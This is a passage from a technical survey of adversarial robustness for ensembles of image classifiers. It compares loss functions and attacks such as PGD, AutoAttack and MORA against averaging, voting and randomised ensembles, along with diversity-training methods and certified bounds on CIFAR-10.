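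| Lower the sum of their cross-entropies for the wrong class | 49.9% | 49.7% | 0.5% |
| Lower the sum of margins, correct members only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Weight margins by $p_i(1-p_i)$, correct members only | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% |

Summing the members' cross-entropies makes the problem worse in an untargeted attack. The loss of a member that is already wrong can grow without limit, so nearly all of the attack's effort goes into increasing it. Summing works well in a targeted attack, because a member that already predicts the target class has little loss left to remove.

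This explains a result that might otherwise seem to support the sum of losses in general. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest, describes a team that came third among the targeted attacks. The team compared the loss of the averaged probability with the average of the members' losses, which are related by Jensen's inequality:

$$-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \big(-\ln p_i\big).$$

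Here $p_i$ is the probability of the target class. A targeted attack tries to lower the loss, so reducing the right-hand side helps by lowering the upper bound on the left. The team found that this worked better than attacking the averaged probability directly with the same number of steps. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss of the true class, and raising the right-hand side does not guarantee that the left will rise. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.54 while the ensemble's loss is only 0.40.

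Several attackers independently thought of ignoring members that are already wrong. The same team dropped a member from a step once its loss was small enough. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) reports that with fixed weights, the search sometimes got stuck before fooling every member. Averaging the gradients of only the members not yet fooled worked best among the methods tested.

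Perdomo and Singer give a theoretical reason to do this. For linear classifiers with two classes, they minimise a weighted sum of

$$\max\{m_i, 0\},$$

which equals the margin while member $i$ is right and zero once it is wrong. They prove that if some permitted change fools all members, gradient descent on this sum gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. For neural networks they pass the margin through a sigmoid first, which produces the weights in the last row of the table. Yu and colleagues use weights that reduce to the same row for two classes.

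Whether to drop a member also depends on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. Pushing a wrong member further gains almost nothing if the ensemble averages probabilities or takes a vote, but it can still flip the prediction if the ensemble averages logits, because logits have no lower limit. The three margins in the example are 6.9, 5.3 and −4.6, so lowering the third below about −12.2 would flip the prediction if the other two stayed the same. When logits are averaged, the attacker needs to reduce exactly the mean logit margin.

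Using logit margins also avoids softmax saturation inside each member. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) checked its averaged-probability ensembles by replacing the probabilities with each member's logit margin and doubling the number of PGD steps until accuracy stopped falling.

### Smooth stand-ins for a vote

A vote needs a stand-in, because its own gradient is useless. The simplest form of BPDA, which skips the problematic part on the backward pass, doesn't fit either, since a vote count looks nothing like the logits behind it. Devvrit and colleagues tested four alternatives:

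- Attack the sum of the members' logits.
- At each step, attack only the least confident member among those still correct.
- Run PGD on the sum of the members' Carlini-Wagner losses.
- Apply that summed loss to just enough members to form a majority, and try every such group.

Trying every group takes three runs for an ensemble of three members, but 35 for seven. The tests used ensembles of three adversarially trained networks and a version of AutoAttack with only its two APGD attacks, each given two restarts. The budget was 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The middle column below instead shows the result of PGD on the most successful pair of members.

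| Training methods of the members | Logit sum | Summed margins, best pair | Weakest correct member |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, TRADES, TRADES | 58.85% | 58.28% | 54.90% |
| TRADES, TRADES, Mądry | 64.95% | 58.83% | 56.03% |
| Mądry, MART, TRADES | 65.22% | 60.59% | 57.32% |

Each row gives figures for a single voting ensemble. In the last row, the choice of stand-in changes the measured accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. It also changes how much diversity appears to help. The ensemble with three different training methods scores 6.4 points higher than the one with three TRADES networks when the attack uses the logit sum, but only 2.4 points higher when the attack targets the weakest correct member.

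Neither method is always stronger. With plain PGD on the three TRADES networks, attacking the logit sum left 57.18% accuracy and attacking the weakest member left 58.88%. An evaluator should therefore run several stand-ins and count an attack on an image as successful if any of them succeeds. The same rule works best when trying all pairs, since different pairs may be vulnerable on different images.

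Another option is to soften each vote by dividing the logits by a small temperature, 0.1 in Yu and colleagues' attack, before applying softmax. The result is closer to a vote than ordinary probabilities are, but the division also magnifies every margin tenfold. In the three-member example, the wrong member's share of the weight would rise from 62% to 99.9%. Yu and colleagues avoid this by setting the weight of every wrong member to zero.

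An attack's success must be checked on the real ensemble, whichever stand-in guides the search. When Devvrit and colleagues combined the Mądry, MART and TRADES networks by adding their logits, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 51.9%. Because adding logits makes a different classifier from voting, reporting that figure for the vote would understate the accuracy measured under their attacks on the vote. The evaluator has to run each altered image through all members, apply the actual rule, and compare the resulting label with the true one. The rule for ties matters too, because three members may vote for three different classes. Devvrit and colleagues broke such ties by choosing one of the members' predictions at random.

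### Attacking only one member

A transfer attack crafts adversarial images on one member and tests them on the ensemble. It takes little compute, but it may leave the measured accuracy far too high. Perdomo and Singer attacked five ImageNet networks on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Their best attack on a single network left the five with an average accuracy of 70.2%, and one of them still labelled 99% of the images correctly. PGD on the sum of the five networks' losses, where each loss stops counting once its network is wrong, reduced the average to 16.2% and the highest accuracy of any network to 36%.

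They also attacked the averaged logits, which left an average of 26.2%. This figure is harder to compare because they used a different algorithm, with about five steps instead of 40. They aimed to fool as many individual members as possible, so the figures don't directly measure how often a combined prediction would be wrong.

The strength of a single-member attack depends heavily on the method that produces the images. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, PGD images from one member greatly reduced the ensemble's accuracy, while images from two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, had little effect. Both search for a small change that just crosses one network's decision boundary, which may explain why their images transferred poorly. When Liao and colleagues combined the perturbations for all members, the same two attacks reduced the ensemble's accuracy to around 70% and 20%.

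### What the members' accuracies imply

An ensemble's adversarial accuracy also can't be determined from the accuracies of its members alone, because it depends on how the ensemble combines their outputs. Suppose that each of three members is robust on two thirds of the test images, and that on every image exactly one member can be fooled. A majority vote is then robust on every image, so its adversarial accuracy is 100%. If the ensemble averages logits instead, the vulnerable member may produce a wrong logit large enough to outweigh the other two. If this happens on every image, adversarial accuracy is 0%.

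The combination of Mądry, MART and TRADES networks shows a mild version of this. Under AutoAttack, MART alone had 54.86% accuracy, but the sum of the three networks' logits had only 51.9%. Devvrit and colleagues found that on the images computed against that sum, TRADES still classified 65.5% correctly and MART 66.8%, but the Mądry network only 48.8%. The Mądry network, the weakest of the three, shifted the sum towards the wrong class. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, fooling two or three of eight members was usually enough to fool an ensemble that averaged its members' outputs.

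If more than half of an ensemble's members are robust at an image, they vote for the true class under every permitted change, so no attack can alter the majority vote. The share of such images is a lower bound on the vote's adversarial accuracy. If the members' robustness can be proved individually, the share of images on which more than half have a proof is a certified accuracy for the vote.

The members' overall percentages say much less, because they don't show whether the members are robust on the same images. If three members have true adversarial accuracies $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the vote's accuracy is at least

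$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3 - 1}{2} .$$

The Mądry, MART and TRADES networks had accuracies of 46.94%, 54.86% and 54.08% under AutoAttack. If those were their true robust accuracies, at least two of the three would be robust on at least 27.9% of images, and a majority vote would be correct on those images. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true minimum could be lower. If the networks were robust on independent sets of images, at least two would be robust on 53.0% of images. The strongest attack on the vote reduced its accuracy to 57.32%.

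Adam and Speciel propose a direct test of whether members fail independently. They take the share of images on which an attack makes all members give the same wrong label, then divide it by the product of the members' individual failure rates. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the members fail independently, while a higher ratio would suggest that they share weaknesses. The ratio depends on the attack, so a weak attack can make the members look more independent than they are.

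The guarantee for votes doesn't hold in reverse, because a vote can be robust at an image where none of its members is. With three members, this happens when each can be fooled but no single change fools two of them. Three members with 0% adversarial accuracy could therefore, in principle, form a vote with 100%. Refuting a claim about the ensemble requires an attack on the ensemble itself, since low accuracies for its members aren't enough.

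The other rules need stronger conditions:

- **Averaged logits or probabilities:** The prediction holds if every member is robust at the image, because the true class then leads in each term of the sum. For three members with averaged probabilities, it is also enough if two of them always give the true class a lead of more than 0.5 over every other class. The third can subtract at most 1 from their combined lead.
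- **Median:** With two classes and an odd number of members, the median of the probabilities gives the same prediction as a vote, so a robust majority is enough. With more classes it is not. Suppose that two members give the true class 0.35 and 0.50, and a rival 0.30 and 0.45, while a third gives them 0 and 1. Two of the three members are right, but the medians are 0.35 for the true class and 0.45 for the rival.

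## Do ensembles stay robust when they are attacked properly?

Ensembles of ordinary networks lose almost all of their adversarial accuracy under an attack adapted to the ensemble, often at perturbation budgets well below 8/255. Ensembles of adversarially trained networks keep a substantial part of their adversarial accuracy. That robustness comes mainly from the individual networks, and combining them usually changes it by only a few percentage points.

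### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked. They searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that fooled the defence, rather than fixing a budget. They drew 100 test images at random and kept those the classifier labelled correctly.

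The first combination, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a copy smoothed by a median filter. It flags the image as adversarial if the three outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours blocks the gradient, so He and colleagues followed the gradients for the original and smoothed images, then checked all three outputs. On CIFAR-10 they fooled the defence on every image with an average change of 0.60, compared with 0.21 for the undefended classifier.

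Fooling colour reduction alone had needed a change of 0.95, which is odd because an image that passes the combined test will usually fool the colour-reduced copy too. The search against colour reduction ignored the rounding and relied on chance to find an image that survived it, so it probably missed smaller changes.

A second experiment combined three detectors that other groups had designed independently. One is a classifier trained to recognise adversarial images, one does the same from the network's inner layers, and one estimates how typical an image's final features are. The combination rejects an image if any detector flags it. The attack treats rejection as an eleventh class and searches for a change that leads to one of the other wrong classes. The average change needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

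He and colleagues attribute this to transfer between the detectors. The third detector added little to the other two because it was evaded by 96% of the images made to evade the first and 92% of those made to evade the second. Images made to evade the third detector transferred much less often, evading the first in 21% of cases and the second in 18%.

The last combination has one general classifier and many specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. On MNIST, He and colleagues made all the relevant members agree on a wrong class chosen in advance. This took an 81% larger change to the image than fooling a single network, so the combination made the attack harder but never prevented it.

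On CIFAR-10, the average changes were all shorter than 1.74, the greatest length that a budget of 8/255 permits. They may still alter individual pixel values by more than 8/255, because a short change can be concentrated in a few of them. The experiments show how little robustness these combinations add, but they therefore do not measure adversarial accuracy at 8/255.

### Four ways to make the members differ

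He et al. attacked ensembles built from existing parts. Later methods trained an ensemble's members together so that adversarial images would transfer less between them. The four best-known of these methods, in their basic form, don't use adversarial training, which tends to lower accuracy on clean images.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), makes the members agree on the true class and disagree about the wrong ones. With $\bar p$ as the average of the members' probabilities, the training loss is

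$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{CE}_i - \alpha\, H(\bar p) - \beta \ln \det\big(\tilde M^{\top} \tilde M\big).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Each column of $\tilde M$ holds one member's probabilities for the nine wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the columns are perpendicular and 0 if one is a linear combination of the others. In the ideal solution for three members, each member spreads its remaining probability over three wrong classes of its own, so no wrong class is an obvious target for an attack on all three. The entropy term is necessary because without it the members would give the true class a probability of 1, leaving none to spread over the wrong classes.

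*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) works on the gradients instead. Its gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises members whose loss gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ point in similar directions, as measured by the cosine similarity

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2 \, \|g_j\|_2} .$$

The paper presents the method as a defence against transfer attacks. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that opposing gradients are hard to achieve with more than two members. Geometry supports this, because the squared length of the sum of $M$ unit vectors can't be negative, so their average pairwise cosine can't fall below $-1/(M-1)$. This limit is −1 for two members, −0.5 for three and about −0.14 for eight. In a large ensemble the gradients can at best be nearly perpendicular on average,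 and perpendicular gradients still leave directions that raise every member's loss.

Another weakness of GAL is that it compares gradients at particular images, while the attacker moves away from them. *TRS* (2021) therefore adds a smoothness requirement. According to *LOTOS* (2024), the reasoning is that the members' gradients must change slowly as the input changes, as well as being misaligned. Otherwise two members could have perpendicular gradients at the original image and nearly parallel ones a few steps away. *TRS* trains on the members' average cross-entropy plus a penalty averaged over all pairs of members.

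DVERGE, by Yang and colleagues, looks for the weaknesses themselves. It picks an image $x$, say of a frog, and an unrelated source image $x_s$, say of a ship. It then alters the ship until layer $l$ of member $i$ responds to it as it does to the frog:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \big\| f_i^{\,l}(z) - f_i^{\,l}(x) \big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The result still looks like a ship, but member $i$ tends to classify it as a frog. The other members train on it with the label "ship", so they learn to ignore the pattern that caused member $i$'s error. The members take turns in both roles, and the layer changes at random with each pass through the training data.

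Yang and colleagues measured transfer within three-member ensembles at a budget of 0.03. Only 3% to 6% of the adversarial images for one DVERGE member fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. In their GAL ensemble, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members, so the penalty had failed to separate that pair.

### What the ensembles claimed, and at which budget

The highest figures for these ensembles were measured at a budget of 0.01, which is about 2.6/255 and less than a third of 8/255. The table lists the developers' results for ADP and DVERGE. For GAL and TRS, it lists the accuracies that Yu and colleagues used as starting points for their re-evaluation, which came from earlier reports or reruns.

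| Ensemble | Attack or origin of the figure | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | PGD, 10 steps | 48.4% | 30.4% | – |
| GAL, 8 members | Starting figure | 56.31% | 12.22% | 1.18% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | PGD, 50 steps, 5 starts | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
| TRS, 8 members | Starting figure | 23.64% | 4.18% | 2.32% |

Even before re-evaluation, none of these ensembles comes near the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry's single network kept at 8/255. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE has low white-box robustness at larger budgets, because it spreads weaknesses across members rather than removing them. Their main claim concerns attackers who can't see inside the model. Against images transferred from ordinary ensembles, eight DVERGE members kept 65.0% accuracy at 0.03. The same ensemble kept only 10.7% against white-box attacks.

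### The three ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues attacked

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-evaluated thirteen published defences and lowered the accuracy of every one. Three of them were ensembles. ADP was the simplest to re-evaluate, because its training loss contains nothing that should mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues kept the published networks and the budget of 0.01, and strengthened the attack in stages:

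| Attack on ADP at 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of a tenth of the budget | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Followed by a boundary attack | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The first change shows how badly the original settings suited the attack. Ten steps of a tenth of the budget can move a pixel value by at most one budget, but its allowed range is two budgets wide. After a random start, about half of the pixel values therefore can't reach the edge they are heading for, even if the gradient never changes sign. The basic iterative method starts at the original image, so it can just reach either edge. This may explain why it beat PGD in the original evaluation at this budget, leaving 46.6% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had noticed its advantage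 over PGD as a warning sign.

The boundary attack in the last two rows starts from an image that the ensemble already mislabels, well outside the budget, and moves along the border between right and wrong predictions towards the original. It can therefore succeed where PGD gets stuck near its starting point. ADP's developers had also used several attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD with the same ten steps, so they had the same fault.

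Tramèr and colleagues were also suspicious because ADP seemed to beat adversarial training at a budget of 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%, but those two figures come from different attacks. ADP led by 31.0% to 27.8% under the basic iterative method and trailed by 30.4% to 32.8% under PGD. The adversarially trained baseline was also weak. Yang and colleagues later trained an ensemble of three networks of the same type on attacked images, and its accuracy was 59.2% at 0.02 under a longer attack.

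EMPIR, the second ensemble, takes a majority vote among three networks: one at full precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2 bits for both. The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1. The attack used an approximate gradient for the low-precision parts, similar to BPDA, but it was not designed for the ensemble.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of that average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. This loss was a first attempt, and they knew it didn't match the ensemble's vote, because an attack needs to fool only two members and the third may stay confident. The attack worked anyway, so they didn't design a better loss.

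Their budget of 0.031 was less than a third of the original 0.1. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true adversarial accuracy can't rise with the budget. If 1.5% is an upper bound at 0.031, it also holds at 0.1, and the published 13.5% was at least 12 points too high, assuming the networks and images were the same.

The third ensemble uses error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that it can be recovered even if a few bits are wrong. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one bit. For example, one member might learn to distinguish cats, ships and trucks from the other seven classes. The ensemble then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the members' predictions. Because the members solve different tasks, the developers hoped that adversarial images would not transfer between them. They reported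 57% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031.

They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible in a correct evaluation, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square. The developers had read the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that gradients were being masked, since the curve should have fallen much further, and found the cause in the code. The program passed each member's output through a sigmoid, took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm for the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 for logits above about 17, and its gradient becomes zero.

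Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switching to the Carlini-Wagner margin loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, and counting the attack as successful if it worked at any step, reduced accuracy to below 5%. Neither the vote in EMPIR nor the codewords required a new kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that combining several networks makes evaluation errors likely, but that a simple attack often works once the tester has found it. They leave open whether some versions of these ideas could improve robustness.

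### How MORA distributes its effort among the members

Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attacks by hand, while Yu and colleagues built a single attack, MORA, for ensembles that combine their members by averaging logits, averaging probabilities or voting. MORA handles two obstacles separately: members that receive the wrong share of the gradient, and a loss that saturates.

For the first, MORA weights each member by how much its margin affects the ensemble's margin. Let $s_y$ be the probability that a member gives the true class and $s_r$ the probability of its strongest rival. When the ensemble averages the probabilities of $M$ members, the basic weight is

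$$\lambda = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{M}\, s_r\,(1 + s_y - s_r) & \text{if the member is right,} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A less confident member with $s_y = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.3$ gets a weight of $0.39/M$. A confident one with 0.95 and 0.03 gets about $0.058/M$, so the attack concentrates on the less confident member until that member fails. A very confident member would receive almost no weight, so Yu and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature of 5 before computing the weights. If the true class's logit is 10 higher than that of its only close rival, this raises the rival's probability from 0.000045 to about 0.12, which gives the member a meaningful weight again.

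For the second obstacle, MORA divides the logits by the current margin, which makes the true class lead by exactly 1 whatever the original scale. The cross-entropy can then no longer saturate. The complete loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\Big(\beta\, \mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i z^{(i)}\big) + (1-\beta)\, \mathrm{norm}(z^{E}),\; y\Big),$$

where $z^{(i)}$ are the logits of member $i$, $z^{E}$ is the ensemble's combined output and norm stands for the division by the margin. At $\beta = 0$ the attack sees only the ensemble, and at $\beta = 1$ only the reweighted members. MORA tries five values of $\beta$ with up to 100 steps each. Its strongest version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, 1,400 in all. The step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks smoothly towards zero.

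### The results against PGD and AutoAttack

Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles of three, five and eight small networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set. They used published models for ADP, GAL and DVERGE but had to train TRS themselves, so its results may not match those of the original models. At a budget of 0.01, with averaged probabilities, six of the ensembles scored as follows:

| Ensemble | Starting figure | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA, 1,400 steps |
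|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.12% | 5.98% | 0.98% | 0.34% |
| ADP, 8 members | 20.20% | 9.22% | 3.94% | 1.32% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 47.42% | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.63% | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.31% | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| TRS, 8 members | 23.64% | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% |

AutoAttack overestimated the accuracy of the GAL ensemble by 10 points, although it used several times as many steps. The error varies between ensembles, so no fixed adjustment can correct for it. For DVERGE, the error shrank as the ensemble grew, and with eight members even plain PGD came within four points of the best attack.

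The combination rule explains most of AutoAttack's shortfall. The eight-member GAL ensemble gave these results under the three rules:

| Rule | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA, 1,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| Majority vote | 49.56% | 31.39% | 20.16% |
| Averaged logits | 53.67% | 30.89% | 30.66% |

When the ensemble averages logits, AutoAttack and MORA give accuracies within a quarter of a point of each other. With the other rules, AutoAttack's figure is 10 or 11 points too high. Averaging probabilities looks 6.6 points more robust than averaging logits under AutoAttack but is 3.2 points less robust under MORA, so AutoAttack also ranks these two rules wrongly. The original results for all four methods used averaged probabilities, which made the ensembles look more robust than they were and was usually not the most robust choice.

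Voting was also less robust than one might expect. An attacker must fool at least half of eight members to defeat their vote, whereas MORA usually needed to fool only two or three when the ensemble averaged their outputs. Even so, the GAL vote was the least robust of the three, and for eight DVERGE members voting kept 46.10%, while averaging logits kept 60.49%.

This is probably because a vote ignores the size of each member's margin. Suppose an attack leaves five of eight members narrowly wrong, with margins of −0.1, and three right, with margins of 5. The vote is wrong, but the mean logit margin is still about 1.8. An attack can easily push individually fragile members just past the decision boundary, so having to fool more of them gives little protection.

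These ensembles have almost no robustness left at larger budgets. At 0.02, 27 of the 36 combinations of method, size and rule had at most 2% accuracy under MORA. At 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, all 36 were below 5%. The best was the eight-member DVERGE ensemble with averaged logits, at 4.42%. Accuracy can't rise with the budget, so all 36 are also below 5% at 8/255.

Results from transfer attacks had already pointed to the problem with ADP. Yang and colleagues measured 4.9% accuracy for an eight-member ADP ensemble under a white-box attack at 0.02, but only 0.4% on adversarial images transferred from ordinary ensembles. The white-box attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that an attacker without access to the ensemble could find.

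### What adversarially trained members contribute

An ensemble's robustness could come from its members, from their diversity or from the act of combining them. Yang and colleagues trained the same type of small network in four ways, which helps to separate these sources. The table shows white-box accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.03 under 50 steps of PGD with five starts, on 1,000 test images and averaged over three training runs.

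| Members | Ordinary training | DVERGE | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 2.2% | 48.2% | 44.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 5.2% | 48.5% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 0% | 10.7% | 48.9% | 40.8% |

Combining ordinary networks adds no robustness at this budget. Even at 0.01, an ensemble of eight kept only 2.8% accuracy. Training the networks to differ adds at most 10.7 points under this attack, and most of that gain disappears under MORA. Adversarial training adds more than 48 points with three members, and adding five more raises accuracy by only 0.7 points. That last gain is uncertain because the sampling error of a single measurement on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points.

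The comparison starts at three members, so it doesn't show how an ensemble compares with a single network. Devvrit and colleagues partly fill that gap with an ensemble of Mądry, MART and TRADES networks. Under the strongest attacks tried, a vote among the three was 2.5 points more accurate than the best member, while the sum of their logits was 3 points less accurate. The underlying accuracies are upper bounds, so the true differences may be smaller or larger. But the members themselves account for more than 50 points of accuracy in either case, and whether combining them helps or harms depends on the rule used.

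*Strength in Numbers* is more favourable to ensembles. It treats adversarial training of ensembles as a way to use more computation to gain robustness, and reports an ensemble that was more robust than its best member. That comparison isn't enough to show that the ensemble is a good use of the computation, because three networks need about three times the computation of one, which could be used for a single larger network instead.

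Adding the DVERGE diversity loss to adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of Yang and colleagues' eight-member ensemble from 79.4% to 85.0%, but lowered its white-box accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 from 48.9% to 40.8%. They attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that learns more of the fragile patterns has less room for the robust ones. At 0.01 the combination was slightly more accurate than adversarial training alone (72.3% against 70.9%), so testing only at that budget would have led to the wrong choice of method for 8/255.

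Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles trained with both losses at 0.03 and found much smaller errors than before, provided that the ensemble averaged its outputs:

| Rule and size | Starting figure | AutoAttack | MORA, 1,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities, 3 members | 45.09% | 42.70% | 42.65% |
| Averaged probabilities, 8 members | 40.80% | 39.40% | 39.35% |
| Majority vote, 3 members | 59.13% | 39.97% | 38.24% |
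| Majority vote, 8 members | 38.93% | 35.54% | 34.03% |

With averaged probabilities, AutoAttack is now almost as strong as MORA, so the difficulty this rule caused for GAL depends on the members as well as the rule. Robust members tend to make less confident predictions, which would keep their gradients from vanishing. The first evaluation still overestimated the robustness of the vote. Its figure of 59.13% for three members made voting appear 14 points more robust than averaging, when it was 4 points less robust.

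Yu and colleagues infer from these results that larger ensembles can harm robustness, since accuracy falls as members are added. Yang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In their combined loss, each member trains on altered images from all the others, so the diversity term grows with the size of the ensemble while the adversarial term doesn't. When they halved the diversity term's weight for eight members, robustness at large budgets rose again. With adversarial training alone, adding members didn't reduce robustness.

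Newer work has moved toward adversarial training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes recent ensemble methods that train against adversarial images from various public models, and others that save time by using faster but weaker attacks while keeping the members' internal features diverse. The second approach needs a particularly strong test, because a network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack.

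### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Some ensembles are designed to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training, rather than to be more robust than their members. They pair a robust network with one that is more accurate on clean images but has little or no robustness. MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, both on the RobustBench leaderboard, are examples.

The basic form of the idea is a weighted average of probabilities. If $g$ is the accurate model, $h$ the robust one and $\alpha$ the weight of the robust one, the score of class $c$ is

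$$(1-\alpha)\, p^{g}_c + \alpha\, p^{h}_c .$$

An attacker who controls $g$ completely can make it give a rival class a probability of 1, so $g$ can subtract at most $1-\alpha$ from the true class's lead. The mixture therefore stays right under every permitted change if the robust model always gives the true class a lead greater than

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} .$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$ this is 0.25. For $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 1, which no lead can exceed, so the guarantee is lost.

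On clean images, the same threshold lets the ensemble correct some of the robust model's mistakes. This happens when the robust model prefers a wrong class by less than 0.25 and the accurate model is almost certain of the right one. The method works well when the robust model has high confidence in its correct predictions, even under attack, and low confidence in its wrong ones. Raising its confidence only in the correct predictions improves the trade-off without changing the labels it predicts.

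MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and an adversarial accuracy of 69.71% at 8/255. Adaptive smoothing has an adversarial accuracy of 68.06%. MixedNUTS misclassifies 151 fewer of the 10,000 clean images than the leaderboard's top network, which is a single model, but 400 more under attack. The top five entries in the April 2026 list all have a higher adversarial accuracy than MixedNUTS, so mixing has improved clean accuracy without setting a record for robustness.

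In the basic mixture, nearly all of the robustness has to come from $h$, since $g$ by itself fails on almost every attacked image. An evaluation still has to attack both models. When $g$ is very confident, it contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the averaged probability, so the attack may fail only because it never pushed $g$ towards the wrong class.

### Proofs for ensembles

A certified accuracy avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. For a vote, a proof for more than half of the members suffices. An ensemble that averages logits can use the size of each member's proven margin as well. For a given rival class, let $m_i(\delta)$ be the true class's lead in member $i$ after a change $\delta$, and let $b_i$ be a proven lower bound on that lead. Then

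$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{M} \sum_i m_i(\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_i b_i .$$

If the right-hand side is positive for every rival, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

With one rival class and bounds of 2.0, −0.3 and −0.5, the average is 0.4, so the averaged ensemble has a proof although only one of its members does. A vote among the same members has none. With bounds of 0.2, 0.2 and −3, the vote has a proof and the averaged ensemble doesn't. Combining members can therefore certify images that most of them can't certify alone, but here too, which images are certified depends on the combination rule.

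This bound ignores the benefit that ensembles are supposed to provide. It adds up the worst case for each member, as if the attacker could apply a different change to each, while a real attacker has to use the same image for all. Some methods bound each member's lead from below by a linear function of the change, $a_i \cdot \delta + c_i$. A tester can then add the functions first and look for a single worst change:

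$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i c_i - \frac{\varepsilon}{M} \Big\| \sum_i a_i \Big\|_1 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \big( c_i - \varepsilon \|a_i\|_1 \big).$$

The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the slopes. For two members with slopes (1, 1) and (1, −1), the separate calculation subtracts $2\varepsilon$ from the average lead, while the joint calculation subtracts only $\varepsilon$ because the second slopes cancel. The same cancellation can point PGD in the wrong direction when a tester attacks the wrong loss, but here it is part of a proof, so the protection is real.

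## How should an ensemble with random members be attacked?

A randomised ensemble draws one of its members for each prediction, so it can give the same image different labels, unlike an ensemble that averages or votes. An altered image may fool it on one draw and not on the next, so the attacker aims to lower the probability of a correct answer. PGD on an average of the members can fail badly at this.

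### Expected accuracy

Suppose that the ensemble draws member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, whatever the image. The attacker knows the members and the probabilities, but has to choose the perturbation before the draw. Adversarial accuracy then becomes an expected accuracy:

$$A_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i\, \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x_n+\delta) = y_n\big],$$

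where $f_i(x)$ is the label that member $i$ gives to $x$. With two equally likely members, each image contributes 1, 0.5 or 0. The evaluator doesn't need to draw anything at random, because running each altered image through all members and adding up the probabilities of those that are right gives the exact value.

An attacker who saw the draw first could tailor the perturbation to the chosen member. Accuracy would then fall to the weighted average of the members' own adversarial accuracies $A_i$, so

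$$A_\varepsilon \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i A_i .$$

Any accuracy above this average is the benefit of hiding which member is drawn. It comes from images on which the attacker could fool several members separately, but not all of them with the same perturbation.

### The argument for randomising

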